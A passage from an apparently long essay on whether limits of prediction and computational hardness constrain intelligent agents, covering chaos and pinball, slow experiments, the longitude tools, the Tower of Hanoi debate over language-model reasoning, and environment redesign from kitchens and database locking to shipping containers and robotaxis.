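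Dyson presented this as a mistake. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* quotes him saying in 1985 lectures that a chaotic motion is "generally neither predictable nor controllable", because a small disturbance leads only to another chaotic motion. That may be true of a single push, but five years later Ott and colleagues showed that a series of small pushes, each based on a new measurement, can keep a chaotic system in a regular motion. Von Neumann's principle was better than Dyson thought, although nobody has controlled the weather with it.

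The atmosphere lacks much of what made the map easy to control. Feedback control usually needs repeated measurements, actions with enough effect, and time to recover from errors. The map has a single variable, which the controller can measure and adjust at every step. The atmosphere has an enormous number of interacting variables. Weather stations and satellites measure only some of them, and a fleet of aircraft can influence very few. Small pushes might still have large effects because the weather is chaotic, but choosing the right push would take very accurate measurements.

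*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that achieving a goal means keeping many linked variables within acceptable limits. Heylighen argues that no physically possible computer could evaluate every outcome these variables might produce together. Feedback avoids that calculation. The human body, for example, keeps its temperature near 37 degrees without a list of everything that might change it. But Ashby also showed that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces, so a body that could shiver in the cold but couldn't sweat would die of heat.

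The map also gives the controller more than one chance. If the controller loses control of x, x wanders for an average of 68 steps and then comes close enough for it to try again. Many real systems allow no second attempt. An aircraft can usually recover from a stall at 10,000 metres, but if it stalls just after take-off it may hit the ground first. An agent that has only one attempt must predict correctly beforehand or stay out of the dangerous region.

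### The pinball debate

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that chaos limits how skilled any intelligence can become at some tasks. Skill often depends on knowing the result of each possible action, and no intelligence can reliably predict certain chaotic motions for long. The group grants that the statistics of a chaotic motion may still be predictable. In the map, for example, we can calculate how often x comes close to 3/4 but can't predict far in advance when it will.

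The group's main example, from *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), is a simplified pinball table where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres and is at least L = 5 centimetres from the others. Shifting the ball's path sideways by a tiny distance s changes the angle at which it strikes the disk's curved edge by at least s/R. The path after the bounce then differs by twice that angle, so by the next disk the gap has grown to at least 2Ls/R, or five times s. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown by a factor of 5^12 to 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disk. Since quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the size of an atom without making its speed less certain, Heninger concluded that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

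Heninger then argued that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. He also raised the obvious difficulty that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the disks, where the motion is chaotic.

Critics thought this concession defeated the argument. A reviewer commenting on the forum version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* accepted the mathematics but denied that limits on prediction imply limits on control, and quoted Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. A commenter on a related post, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, said expert players keep the machine in states from which they can continue to control it.

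Another commenter on the pinball post observed that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. The delay calculation for the map supports this, since reacting one step sooner allows measurements to be half as accurate. The commenter's example was the tokamak, a fusion machine that confines extremely hot gas with magnetic fields. Without correction the gas would escape within milliseconds, but fast, fairly simple control systems hold it in place. These systems still sometimes lose control, and the resulting "disruptions" can damage the machine, so errors need to be recoverable even when control is fast.

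Some unstable systems can be stabilized without measuring them. A pendulum balanced upright normally falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates fast enough. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* uses a version of this example. It also argues that if chaos prevented effective planning in general, it would have prevented human achievements too. According to the post, a real limit would require people to have already found nearly all the exploitable regularities in the world, and nobody has shown this.

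Heninger and his critics agree that nobody can predict the ball's path among the disks for long, and that good players keep it away from them. They disagree about whether this counts as a limit on skill. The answer depends on the goal. A player who wants a high score loses little by avoiding the disks, but avoiding them doesn't help someone who has bet on which disk the ball will hit on its twentieth bounce. Similarly, a couple planning an outdoor wedding can hire a tent instead of forecasting the weather three months ahead, but a tent doesn't help a gambler who has bet on rain that day.

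Ganguly makes the more general claim that no agent can calculate, for every possible system, how far ahead it can predict, but the paper only sketches a proof. Even if the claim is correct, an agent can still calculate the limit for a particular system, as with the 33 steps above, and a controller often needs to know only that its next prediction is good enough.

In many fields, scarce data are a bigger problem than chaos. A commenter defending Heninger gave a hypothetical example in which published studies put the chance that a food causes some illness between 30 and 70 percent. A superintelligence that read everything available might narrow this to between 56 and 68 percent, but it would need new measurements to do better. A critic replied that nobody knows in advance where such a limit lies in any given field. On both views, thinking harder about the same data eventually stops helping,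 and the agent then has to run a test.

### Tests that take time

Tests take time, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells divide or metal corrode faster. If n tests must run one after another and each takes time t, no agent can finish in less than n × t.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) explored this limit in a simulation. Agents made progress by testing hypotheses, and more intelligent agents were better at choosing which to test next. With probability β an agent picked the best hypothesis, and otherwise it picked one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses were useful, its chance of picking a useful one was β + (1 − β)r.

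An agent with β = 0.9 is therefore 8.3 times as likely to choose well as one with β = 0.1 when one hypothesis in a hundred is useful, but only 1.7 times as likely when half of them are. It can't be more than nine times as likely, however rare useful hypotheses become. In the simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed about nine tests, so it took an average of 902 units of time when each test took 100 units and 9.4 when each took one.

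These results largely follow from the assumptions. Luuk fixed the time per test in advance and had each agent test one hypothesis at a time, so no agent could design an experiment that settled several questions at once. The ceiling of nine also depends on how good the weaker agent is. Against an agent with β = 0.0009, the ceiling was 1,000 and the largest advantage in the simulations was about 82.

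The bound n × t is certain, but a clever experimenter can often make n much smaller. Suppose one of 1,000 barrels of wine contains a contaminant and a test takes a week. Testing the barrels one at a time could take 999 weeks. Testing a mixture from half of the remaining barrels each week would take ten, because ten halvings reduce 1,000 to one. The quickest way is to number the barrels in binary and test ten mixtures at once, one for each digit. Each mixture contains wine from every barrel whose number has a 1 in that digit's place. The positive tests show which digits of the contaminated barrel's number are 1, which identifies it after one week, and no amount of intelligence would get the answer from this test sooner.

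Running tests side by side doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. A plant breeder can't select the best plants of the tenth generation before growing the ninth. It may still be possible to reduce t, though. Breeders who keep spring wheat under lights for 22 hours a day can grow up to six generations a year, compared with two or three in an ordinary greenhouse. Ten generations then take about 20 months instead of at least 40.

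Tests on software usually take much less time, and Luuk accepts that the argument is weaker there. L* could run its three million tests on a simulated machine in seconds if each took a microsecond. If the box were a physical device that took a day to respond, the same tests would take more than 8,000 years, unless the learner had many copies of the device.

Some of the hardest tests to shorten are in medicine. A trial that measures whether a drug helps patients survive for five years takes at least five years. Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but that doesn't directly show whether patients live longer. To find out whether the sign predicts survival, someone has to follow patients for the full five years at least once.

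## Building tools that do the hard part once

When an agent can't avoid hard work, it may still be able to do the work once and reuse the result. If a tool takes C units of work to build, and a task takes a units without the tool and b with it, the tool has saved as much work as it took to build after C/(a − b) uses. For example, a tool that takes 1,000 hours to build and saves half an hour per use reaches that point after 2,000 uses. People can use the tool even if they couldn't build it themselves.

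The search for a way to find longitude at sea produced two such tools, a clock and a book of tables.

### Longitude and Harrison's clock

A sailor can find latitude from the height of the Sun at noon, but finding longitude requires comparing the ship's local time with the time in Greenwich, which is difficult to know at sea. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or 15 degrees an hour, so if the Sun shows that it is noon on the ship when it is 3 p.m. in Greenwich, the ship is 45 degrees west of Greenwich.

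The Longitude Act of 1714 offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea to within half a degree, which is 30 nautical miles at the equator. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so half a degree corresponds to two minutes. A clock on a six-week voyage could therefore drift by at most just under three seconds a day.

Good pendulum clocks could manage this on land. At sea, the ship's rolling disturbed the pendulum, and temperature changes affected the metal parts. John Harrison, a joiner and clockmaker, presented his first design for a sea clock in 1730 and spent about three decades on the problem. His fourth timekeeper, H4, was a large watch about 13 centimetres across. It ticked five times a second, so the slow rolling of a ship hardly disturbed it, and a strip of two metals compensated for temperature changes.

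Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica in 1761. After 81 days, allowing for its usual daily drift, it was about five seconds slow, an error of little more than one nautical mile. The Board of Longitude, which judged the entries, insisted on a second trial. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, H4 was wrong by about 39 seconds after 47 days, or just under ten arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) of longitude. This was a third of the error the Act allowed.

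### The astronomers' tables

Astronomers used the Moon as the clock. It moves against the stars by just over half a degree an hour. The navigator measured the angle between the Moon and the Sun or a star, then corrected it for the bending of light in the atmosphere and for the observer's position on the Earth. The navigator then looked up the Greenwich time at which the Moon would be at that angle.

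The method needed very accurate measurements, because the Earth turns about 27 times as fast as the Moon moves across the stars. A one-arcminute error in the angle became an error of about 27 arcminutes in longitude, or nearly half a degree.

It also needed accurate predictions of the Moon's position years ahead, which are difficult because both the Earth and the Sun pull on the Moon, and this "three-body problem" has no simple general solution. In the 1750s the astronomer Tobias Mayer combined mathematical theory with observations to produce tables that were accurate enough. Nevil Maskelyne, soon to become Astronomer Royal, published a full method for navigators in 1763, but the calculation took about four hours for each fix.

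Much of that time went on working out where the Moon would be, which was the same for every ship. Maskelyne's *Nautical Almanac*, first issued for 1767, supplied the results in advance. It listed the Moon's distance from the Sun and several stars at three-hour intervals, and cut the navigator's calculation to about half an hour. Maskelyne paid people to do the sums at home. Two of them worked out each month's figures independently, and a third compared the results. Maskelyne later dismissed two who had copied from each other.

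If a year's tables took 10,000 hours to produce and saved three and a half hours per fix, the time saved would exceed the time spent after about 2,900 fixes. A hundred ships would reach that total in a year if each took a fix every twelve days.

Both tools worked. On the 1764 voyage, Maskelyne's own lunar observations were off by about 30 nautical miles, compared with about ten for H4. But the watch was slow and expensive to reproduce. Larcum Kendall took more than two years to make the first copy, and the Royal Navy did not regularly supply such clocks to its ships until about 1825. In 1774, the naturalist Georg Forster, who sailed with James Cook and two of the new clocks, still considered lunar distances the best and most precise method.

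A clock's error builds up during a voyage, while the error of a lunar fix does not depend on how long the ship has been at sea. With good instruments and later tables, the lunar error was typically about a quarter of a degree, which a clock with an unknown drift of one second a day reaches after 60 days. Navigators therefore used the Moon to check their clocks, and relied on the clocks when cloud or a new moon made lunar observations impossible. They used the two methods together for decades, and British almanacs printed lunar distances until 1906. Satellite navigation, which relies on transmitters placed in orbit, has since replaced both for everyday use.

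Harrison's watch let him avoid the problem of predicting the Moon's motion, but astronomers solved that problem well enough for navigation at almost the same time. It was also not intractable in the sense of complexity theory, because they had to predict the motion of only one Moon.

### Why short tables probably can't solve NP-complete problems

The *Almanac* could be short because navigators asked only a few questions, whose answers changed smoothly. A year contains 2,920 three-hour intervals, and a navigator could estimate the values in between. An NP-complete problem has far more instances, and changing a single condition can change the answer from "yes" to "no". A table answering every 300-bit instance would need 2^300 entries, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

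A better-designed table might be much shorter and still help with every instance. Suppose an agent has unlimited time to prepare one table for each instance size n, but the table's length can't exceed a fixed power of n. Nobody has proved that an ordinary program couldn't use these tables to solve every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. But Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if a program could do this, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, and most theorists think it doesn't.

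The hierarchy sorts questions by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". "Is there a tour of at most 100 kilometres?" is an NP question, with a single "there is". A delivery firm with 200 customers, exactly half of whom order on any given day, could ask a question that seems harder:

*For every possible set of 100 customers, is there a tour of at most 100 kilometres?*

Further levels add more alternations between "there is" and "for every", as when a chess player asks whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move that wins. Most theorists believe each extra alternation allows harder questions. If the hierarchy collapsed, alternations beyond some level would not allow harder questions.

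A short table for finding tours would make the order of the two phrases interchangeable. The firm could ask instead:

*Is there a table that, for every possible set of 100 customers, leads to a tour of at most 100 kilometres?*

The new question has the same answer as the original. If the table exists, it finds a suitable tour whenever there is one, and a faulty table can't produce a false "yes" because anyone can add up the length of the tour it leads to. The new question starts with "there is" instead of "for every", so in a longer question the same swap puts two "there is" phrases next to each other, and they merge into one. Repeating this reduces any fixed number of alternations to two.

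The result assumes that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It also doesn't rule out tables that help with most instances, or only with a narrow family of them. The delivery firm can calculate the driving distance between each pair of its customers once and reuse those 19,900 numbers every day, although it still has to find a tour.

Preparation can also save part of the work without making a problem tractable. In 1980 Martin Hellman described an attack on ciphers that begins with about N steps of preparation, where N is the number of possible keys. If the attacker can get a chosen message encrypted, they can then recover most keys in about N^(2/3) steps each, using a table of about N^(2/3) entries. For 56-bit keys this reduces the work per key from about 7 × 10^16 steps to 2 × 10^11. For 128-bit keys each recovery would still take about 5 × 10^25 steps,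 and the preparation would also be infeasible.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A language model can build a tool by writing a program. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, led to a dispute over whether tests of a model's reasoning should allow this. The paper tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step.

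The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. A player must move a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move the other n − 1 disks to the spare peg before moving the largest disk, and then move them again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

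The models had to list every move. The researchers collected 25 attempts per model at each size and gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They checked the moves with a simulator that accepted any legal solution. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more they solved almost nothing. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of puzzles with eight disks before collapsing at nine. Giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

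*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a similar limit of roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 when they had to give the whole solution at once.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the format of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about ten tokens per move, listing the solution for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. Lawsen instead asked for a Lua program that would print the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gave no exact success rates and ran too few trials for a strong statistical test. Still, at that rate, a full list of moves takes more than 5,000 tokens for nine or more disks, while the same program works for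 any number of disks.

The token limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well below the limit, and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. One output broke off with the explanation "to avoid making this too long". In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. This is a good reply, since stopping to save space wouldn't explain an illegal move made before the stop.

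Lawsen was right that another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The original experiment counted these cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticised the use of unsolvable cases, and the revised Apple paper leaves them out.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, retested Apple's puzzles with tools. They gave three reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts a Python interpreter for running programs and a scratchpad for storing intermediate results. They report that, with suitable tools, the reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones at every level of difficulty. The Apple researchers had found no such advantage on the easiest and hardest puzzles.

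Shojaee and colleagues defended the ban on tools by comparing their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to test what the student understands. They added that programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning.

That is a fair defence of a test of unaided reasoning, but the complexity objection is about what an agent can achieve, and an agent will use whatever tools it has. A navigator could use the *Almanac* without being able to predict the Moon's motion. But the point about training data weakens Lawsen's result as evidence for the reply. Recalling a textbook program is much easier than inventing a new kind of tool, which took Harrison decades.

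### Small errors in long solutions

A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly even if it understands the puzzle. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes L moves without an error with probability p^L. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at ten per move | Chance of no error at 99.5 percent accuracy per move | Chance of no error at 99.9 percent |
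|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86 percent | 97 percent |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28 percent | 77 percent |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6 percent | 36 percent |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost zero | 1.7 percent |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Across the puzzles, accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50 percent. They proposed that a model following a real algorithm should get worse gradually, while one relying on pattern matching should collapse abruptly. But the formula above, which they also give, predicts an abrupt collapse on the Tower of Hanoi even for a model that follows the right algorithm and makes occasional slips.

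*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the small-error explanation. The researchers asked models for only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the pattern matched a model in which small random errors add up.

A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though. At the eight-disk rate of about one error every 40 moves, more than half of all five-disk solutions would fail, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those puzzles. Errors must therefore become more frequent as the number of disks grows. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the collapse remained when they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. That rules out one source of error, but a model can still lose track of the disks.

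A system can reduce such errors by handling each move separately. *LEAD* (2026) tests a set-up in which the model has the best strategy but is given only the current position, and must output one move and the resulting position. This makes it possible to distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position.

Repeating each step and taking the most common answer reduces errors further. If each answer has a one in a hundred chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority of nine answers is wrong only about once in 80 million moves. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error by having a model work out one move at a time and voting on each move. They gave the model the strategy, so the result shows that their system could reliably carry out a known method, but not that it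 could find one.

### What a short program can't shorten

A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi needs only a few lines, but the number of moves it prints doubles with each added disk. With 64 disks, a computer printing a billion moves a second would take about 585 years. Writing the program saves the model from working out each move, but moving the disks still takes every one of those moves.

The length of a solution is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find. As Lawsen points out, choosing the next move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial. A player can move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The puzzle is not NP-hard, so the models' failures and their success with programs don't show how an AI would cope with an NP-hard problem.

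Blocks World, another of Apple's puzzles, comes closer. The instructions were to rearrange stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible. Lawsen notes that finding the minimum is NP-hard, while a fast method can find a solution close to it. A model could write a program to do either, but unless P = NP, any program that always finds the minimum will be slow on some large instances. The simulator accepted any legal solution, so a model could have passed without finding the minimum.

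Pencil puzzles such as Sudoku offer another comparison, because many are NP-complete when the grid can be any size. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 27 percent of puzzles when asked directly and 56 percent when it worked as an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 36.7 percent. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the direct test used 300 puzzles and the agent test used only 30 or 60. The scores also don't show how the work grows with grid size, which is what NP-completeness concerns.

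## Arranging the world so that the hard problem does not arise

An agent can use a tool to get better at a task. It can also change its surroundings to make the task easier, as a delivery firm does when it installs parcel lockers. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions, call this environment redesign.

### Redesign as a planning problem

A redesign problem consists of a starting environment, a set of allowed changes, a cost for each change, and a measure of how good the result is. If D is a set of changes, C(D) is its total cost, V(D) is the value of the measure once someone has made those changes, and B is the budget, the task is to

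choose D to maximise V(D), subject to C(D) ≤ B.

*Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2017) takes V to be the reward an agent can expect if it acts optimally in the new environment. One example is a robot vacuuming a living room. Removing a chair may open a shortcut, but it may also let the robot into a corner where it gets stuck. A high-friction floor tile makes the robot less likely to slip.

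The researchers tested the idea on this robot and on five standard planning puzzles. One to three changes cut the expected cost of the task by 15 to 54 percent, depending on the puzzle and the number of changes. These were small simulated cases, and the researchers had picked changes likely to help, such as a spare tyre for a car that gets punctures.

Finding the best changes also took a lot of computation. Within the 30-minute limit, the researchers found the optimum for eight of ten living rooms when one change was allowed, but for none when three were allowed. Each additional possible change doubles the number of combinations, and *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) describes the resulting search as usually intractable. Here too, people can settle for a good answer. *On the Origin of Environments by Means of Natural Selection* (2002) describes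 three simple experiments in which a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, shaped the surroundings of a simulated robot.

A single change to the environment is sometimes enough. In an example from Pozanco and colleagues, a robot starts in the middle of the bottom row of a five-by-five grid and takes a shortest route to one of the two top corners. An observer wants to know which corner. The robot can move up four times before it has to turn, so the observer may watch four moves without finding out. If the designer blocks the first upward move, the robot has to start by going left or right, which immediately reveals its destination.

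The best design depends on the measure. If the aim is to keep the robot's destination private, the best design for the same grid removes four other moves, so the robot has to go straight up before it turns.

A change, like a tool, is also worth making only if its benefits outweigh the effort it takes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a restaurant where a robot waiter can't pass between two tables and takes a detour that puzzles the customers. Barriers would make the reason obvious. They could go in six places, which gives 64 possible designs. When the robot served each customer once, the best design had no barriers, because the effort of building them outweighed the confusion they prevented. When it served the same customers up to ten times, two barriers were worth building. The calculation assumed that people get used to odd behaviour, so each visit counted nine-tenths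 as much as the one before, and ten visits counted as about 6.5.

The same book gives locking the robot in a cage as an example of a bad measure. Its behaviour would then be perfectly easy to understand, but the robot would never serve a meal.

### Kitchens and hospitals

People redesign their surroundings all the time without calculating anything. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, argued that much of the regularity that looks natural in the world exists because someone imposed it to make planning and learning easier. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, added that an agent which stays in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities as well as discover them. Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995), in *The stabilization of environments*, used the word "stabilization" for habits of this kind, such as always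 putting the hammer back in the same drawer to avoid having to search for it.

In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), Agre and Horswill examined how such habits reduce the need for thought. They use "lifeworld" to mean an environment together with the customary ways of using it. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments after every use, wrap clean tongue depressors in paper and disinfect rooms on a schedule, whether or not any particular surface needs it. Staff can then treat a wrapped instrument as clean without testing it. In principle, a hospital could instead look for contaminated surfaces, though germs are invisible, or monitor every patient for infection and treat each case that became severe.

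The researchers also wrote a program, Toast, that plays a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. In one run it made an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and cleaned up. Finding the quickest way to share pans and burners among many dishes is a scheduling problem, and such problems are generally NP-hard. Toast doesn't make a schedule. At each tick of the clock it does the following:

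1. Pick some food that is already being prepared.
2. Look up the next step for that food in a table.
3. Carry out the step if the necessary tools are clean, and otherwise clean one of them.

This works because of how the kitchen is arranged. An egg goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, so there is never more than one next step to consider. A dirty spoon can be washed without disturbing anything else. Toast doesn't have to keep track of which eggs it is using, because in one version any egg on the counter or in a pan is in use, and any egg in the refrigerator is not. Horswill, in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, describes the general principle that a simpler mechanism can produce the same behaviour as a more complicated one if the environment meets some condition.

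Agre and Horswill proved that, under their assumptions, a cook following simple rules of this sort eventually finishes every dish. They did not prove that breakfast will be ready as early as possible, so Toast also relies on the cook accepting a good-enough schedule.

Bowls and burners are harder to share than spoons because they stay occupied for a long time. Two cooks might each hold a bowl and wait for the other's. Agre and Horswill point out that people usually deal with this by owning enough bowls, and only occasionally by scheduling.

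### Locking a database

Extra copies don't help when two people need to change the same bank account. Databases handle this with a locking rule, which illustrates both the benefits and the drawbacks of arranging the world to avoid a hard problem.

A transaction is a group of steps that belong together, such as taking money out of one account and putting it into another. A busy database runs many transactions at once and interleaves their steps. An interleaving is safe if its result matches that of running the transactions one after another in some order, called a serial order. Twenty transactions have about 2.4 × 10^18 serial orders. In 1979 Christos Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether an interleaving is equivalent to any serial order is NP-complete, in a model that records only which items each transaction reads and writes.

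Suppose accounts A and B each hold $100. One transaction transfers $10 from A to B. The other adds 10 percent interest to each account. If each transaction takes two indivisible steps, first on A and then on B, there are six ways to interleave the steps.

| Order of steps | Final balances of A and B | Matches a serial order? | Locking rule allows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer A, transfer B, interest A, interest B | $99, $121 | Yes | Yes |
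| Transfer A, interest A, transfer B, interest B | $99, $121 | Yes | No |
| Transfer A, interest A, interest B, transfer B | $99, $120 | No | No |
| Interest A, transfer A, transfer B, interest B | $100, $121 | No | No |
| Interest A, transfer A, interest B, transfer B | $100, $120 | Yes | No |
| Interest A, interest B, transfer A, transfer B | $100, $120 | Yes | Yes |

In the third row the $10 is between accounts when the bank pays interest, so the customer loses a dollar. In the fourth row the same $10 earns interest twice.

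The locking rule requires a transaction to lock each item before using it and keep all its locks until it finishes. No other transaction can use a locked item. So whichever transaction reaches account A first finishes before the other can start.

The rule is safe for any number of transactions because, if two of them use the same item, the second has to wait until the first has finished. Conflicts therefore always follow the order in which the transactions finish, and the result is the same as if they had run one at a time in that order. The database never has to check whether an interleaving is safe, because unsafe ones can't occur.

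The rule also prevents the two harmless interleavings in the second and fifth rows. A looser version allows both by letting a transaction release locks once it has taken every lock it will need. But another transaction may then use a result that the database later has to cancel, which is why many systems keep at least some of a transaction's locks until it ends.

Locks can also cause deadlock. Suppose the interest transaction starts with B instead of A. The transfer locks A, the interest transaction locks B, and each waits for the other's account. Databases usually check for such circular waits, cancel one of the transactions and run it again. Programmers can prevent them by requiring every transaction to take its locks in alphabetical order. A transaction that holds B then can't be waiting for A, so a circular wait can't form. This works only if each transaction can identify the accounts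 it needs before it locks the later ones.

Databases can also avoid the NP-complete question without locking. A fast test checks whether the conflicts between transactions form a circle. It accepts all four safe orders in the table, but rejects some safe orders in more complicated cases. Many databases instead give up part of the guarantee for speed. By default, PostgreSQL, a widely used database, permits some interleavings that match no serial order, and programmers must request stricter treatment where they need it.

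### Shipping containers

Before containers, dock workers had to fit barrels, sacks and crates of every shape into a curved hold. In *The Box*, his history of the shipping container, Marc Levinson describes a study of one voyage by the freighter *Warrior* in 1954. The ship carried 194,582 items in 1,156 shipments from 151 cities.

In April 1956 Malcom McLean, the owner of a trucking company, sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker, the Ideal X. According to Levinson, loading loose cargo on a medium-sized ship cost $5.83 a ton that year, and McLean's experts put the cost for the Ideal X at 15.8 cents a ton, about a thirty-seventh as much. These figures leave out the cost of the containers and of the cranes, ships and ports that the system later required.

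Someone still has to fit odd shapes into each uniform container, but they can do it at the factory, one small box at a time, while no ship is waiting. The crane operator can then load the containers without considering what is inside.

Economists disagree about how much of the later growth in trade containers caused. Daniel Bernhofen, Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Kneller estimated in a 2013 working paper that, among 22 industrial countries, trade between two countries rose by 320 percent in the five years after both adopted containers, and by 790 percent over 20 years. These figures are hard to interpret because countries that expected more trade had more reason to build container ports. David Hummels found in 2007 that ocean freight prices had not clearly fallen in the early decades of container shipping, partly because fuel became more expensive. Faster and more reliable delivery may have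 mattered more than price.

Deciding where to put each container on the ship remained a hard problem. Cranes reach a stack only from above. If a container for Rotterdam sits under one for Hamburg and the ship calls at Rotterdam first, the crane has to lift the Hamburg container off and put it back. In 2000 Mordecai Avriel, Michal Penn and Naomi Shpirer proved that minimising the number of these extra moves is NP-hard. The largest ships now carry the equivalent of more than 24,000 twenty-foot containers, and planners also have to keep them balanced. Planners use heuristics, and a poor plan wastes some crane time. Containers replaced a hard problem that held up every ship with one for which approximate solutions are good enough.

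### Enveloping

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the general practice of fitting the world to machines "enveloping". The term comes from robotics, where an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2013) observed that engineers used to build envelopes either around a single machine, as with a dishwasher, or inside a factory. He argued that digital technology was now enveloping the world outside as well.

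A dishwasher doesn't have to recognise a plate or hold a sponge, because racks keep the dishes in place and a sealed box contains the water. It may clean better than a person, but Floridi (2020) notes in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* that it doesn't need intelligence to do so. He describes AI as a "divorce" between solving problems successfully and having to be intelligent to do it.

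This supports the reply to the complexity objection, but it also means that a machine's success may depend on its envelope, just as a dishwasher can clean only the dishes loaded into it.

Warehouses are the largest example with mobile robots. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose robots read barcodes on the floor, slide under shelves and carry them to workers at the edge of the storage area. People normally stay out of the area where the robots drive, so the robots don't have to predict what a person will do. In July 2025 Amazon said it had deployed its millionth robot, with robots at more than 300 sites. The million robots include other types, some of which can move among people.

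Each robot can locate itself using the floor markings, but the markings don't determine which robot should go first. Finding the best set of routes for many robots that mustn't collide is NP-hard. Amazon said a new AI model for directing the fleet would cut travel time by 10 percent, which suggests that the earlier routes were good enough to run a business but noticeably worse than the best possible routes.

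Driverless taxis apply the same idea on public roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, maps an area in detail before carrying passengers there, and its cars stay inside the mapped area. The company chooses which streets to serve rather than rebuilding them, and it benefits from the lane markings, signals and traffic rules that cities had already provided to make human drivers predictable.

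In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu's Apollo Go, a similar service that operates mostly in China, reported that it had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. In Waymo's own analysis of 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence that the cars are safe where Waymo has chosen to operate, but much weaker evidence of how they would do on an unmapped mountain road in snow.

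Even a well-mapped city has conditions that a map can't settle in advance. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. Later that month a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and Waymo cars blocked some junctions. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. The procedure was adequate for scattered failures but broke down when a whole district lost the working lights that the cars relied on.

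### Who pays and who has to agree

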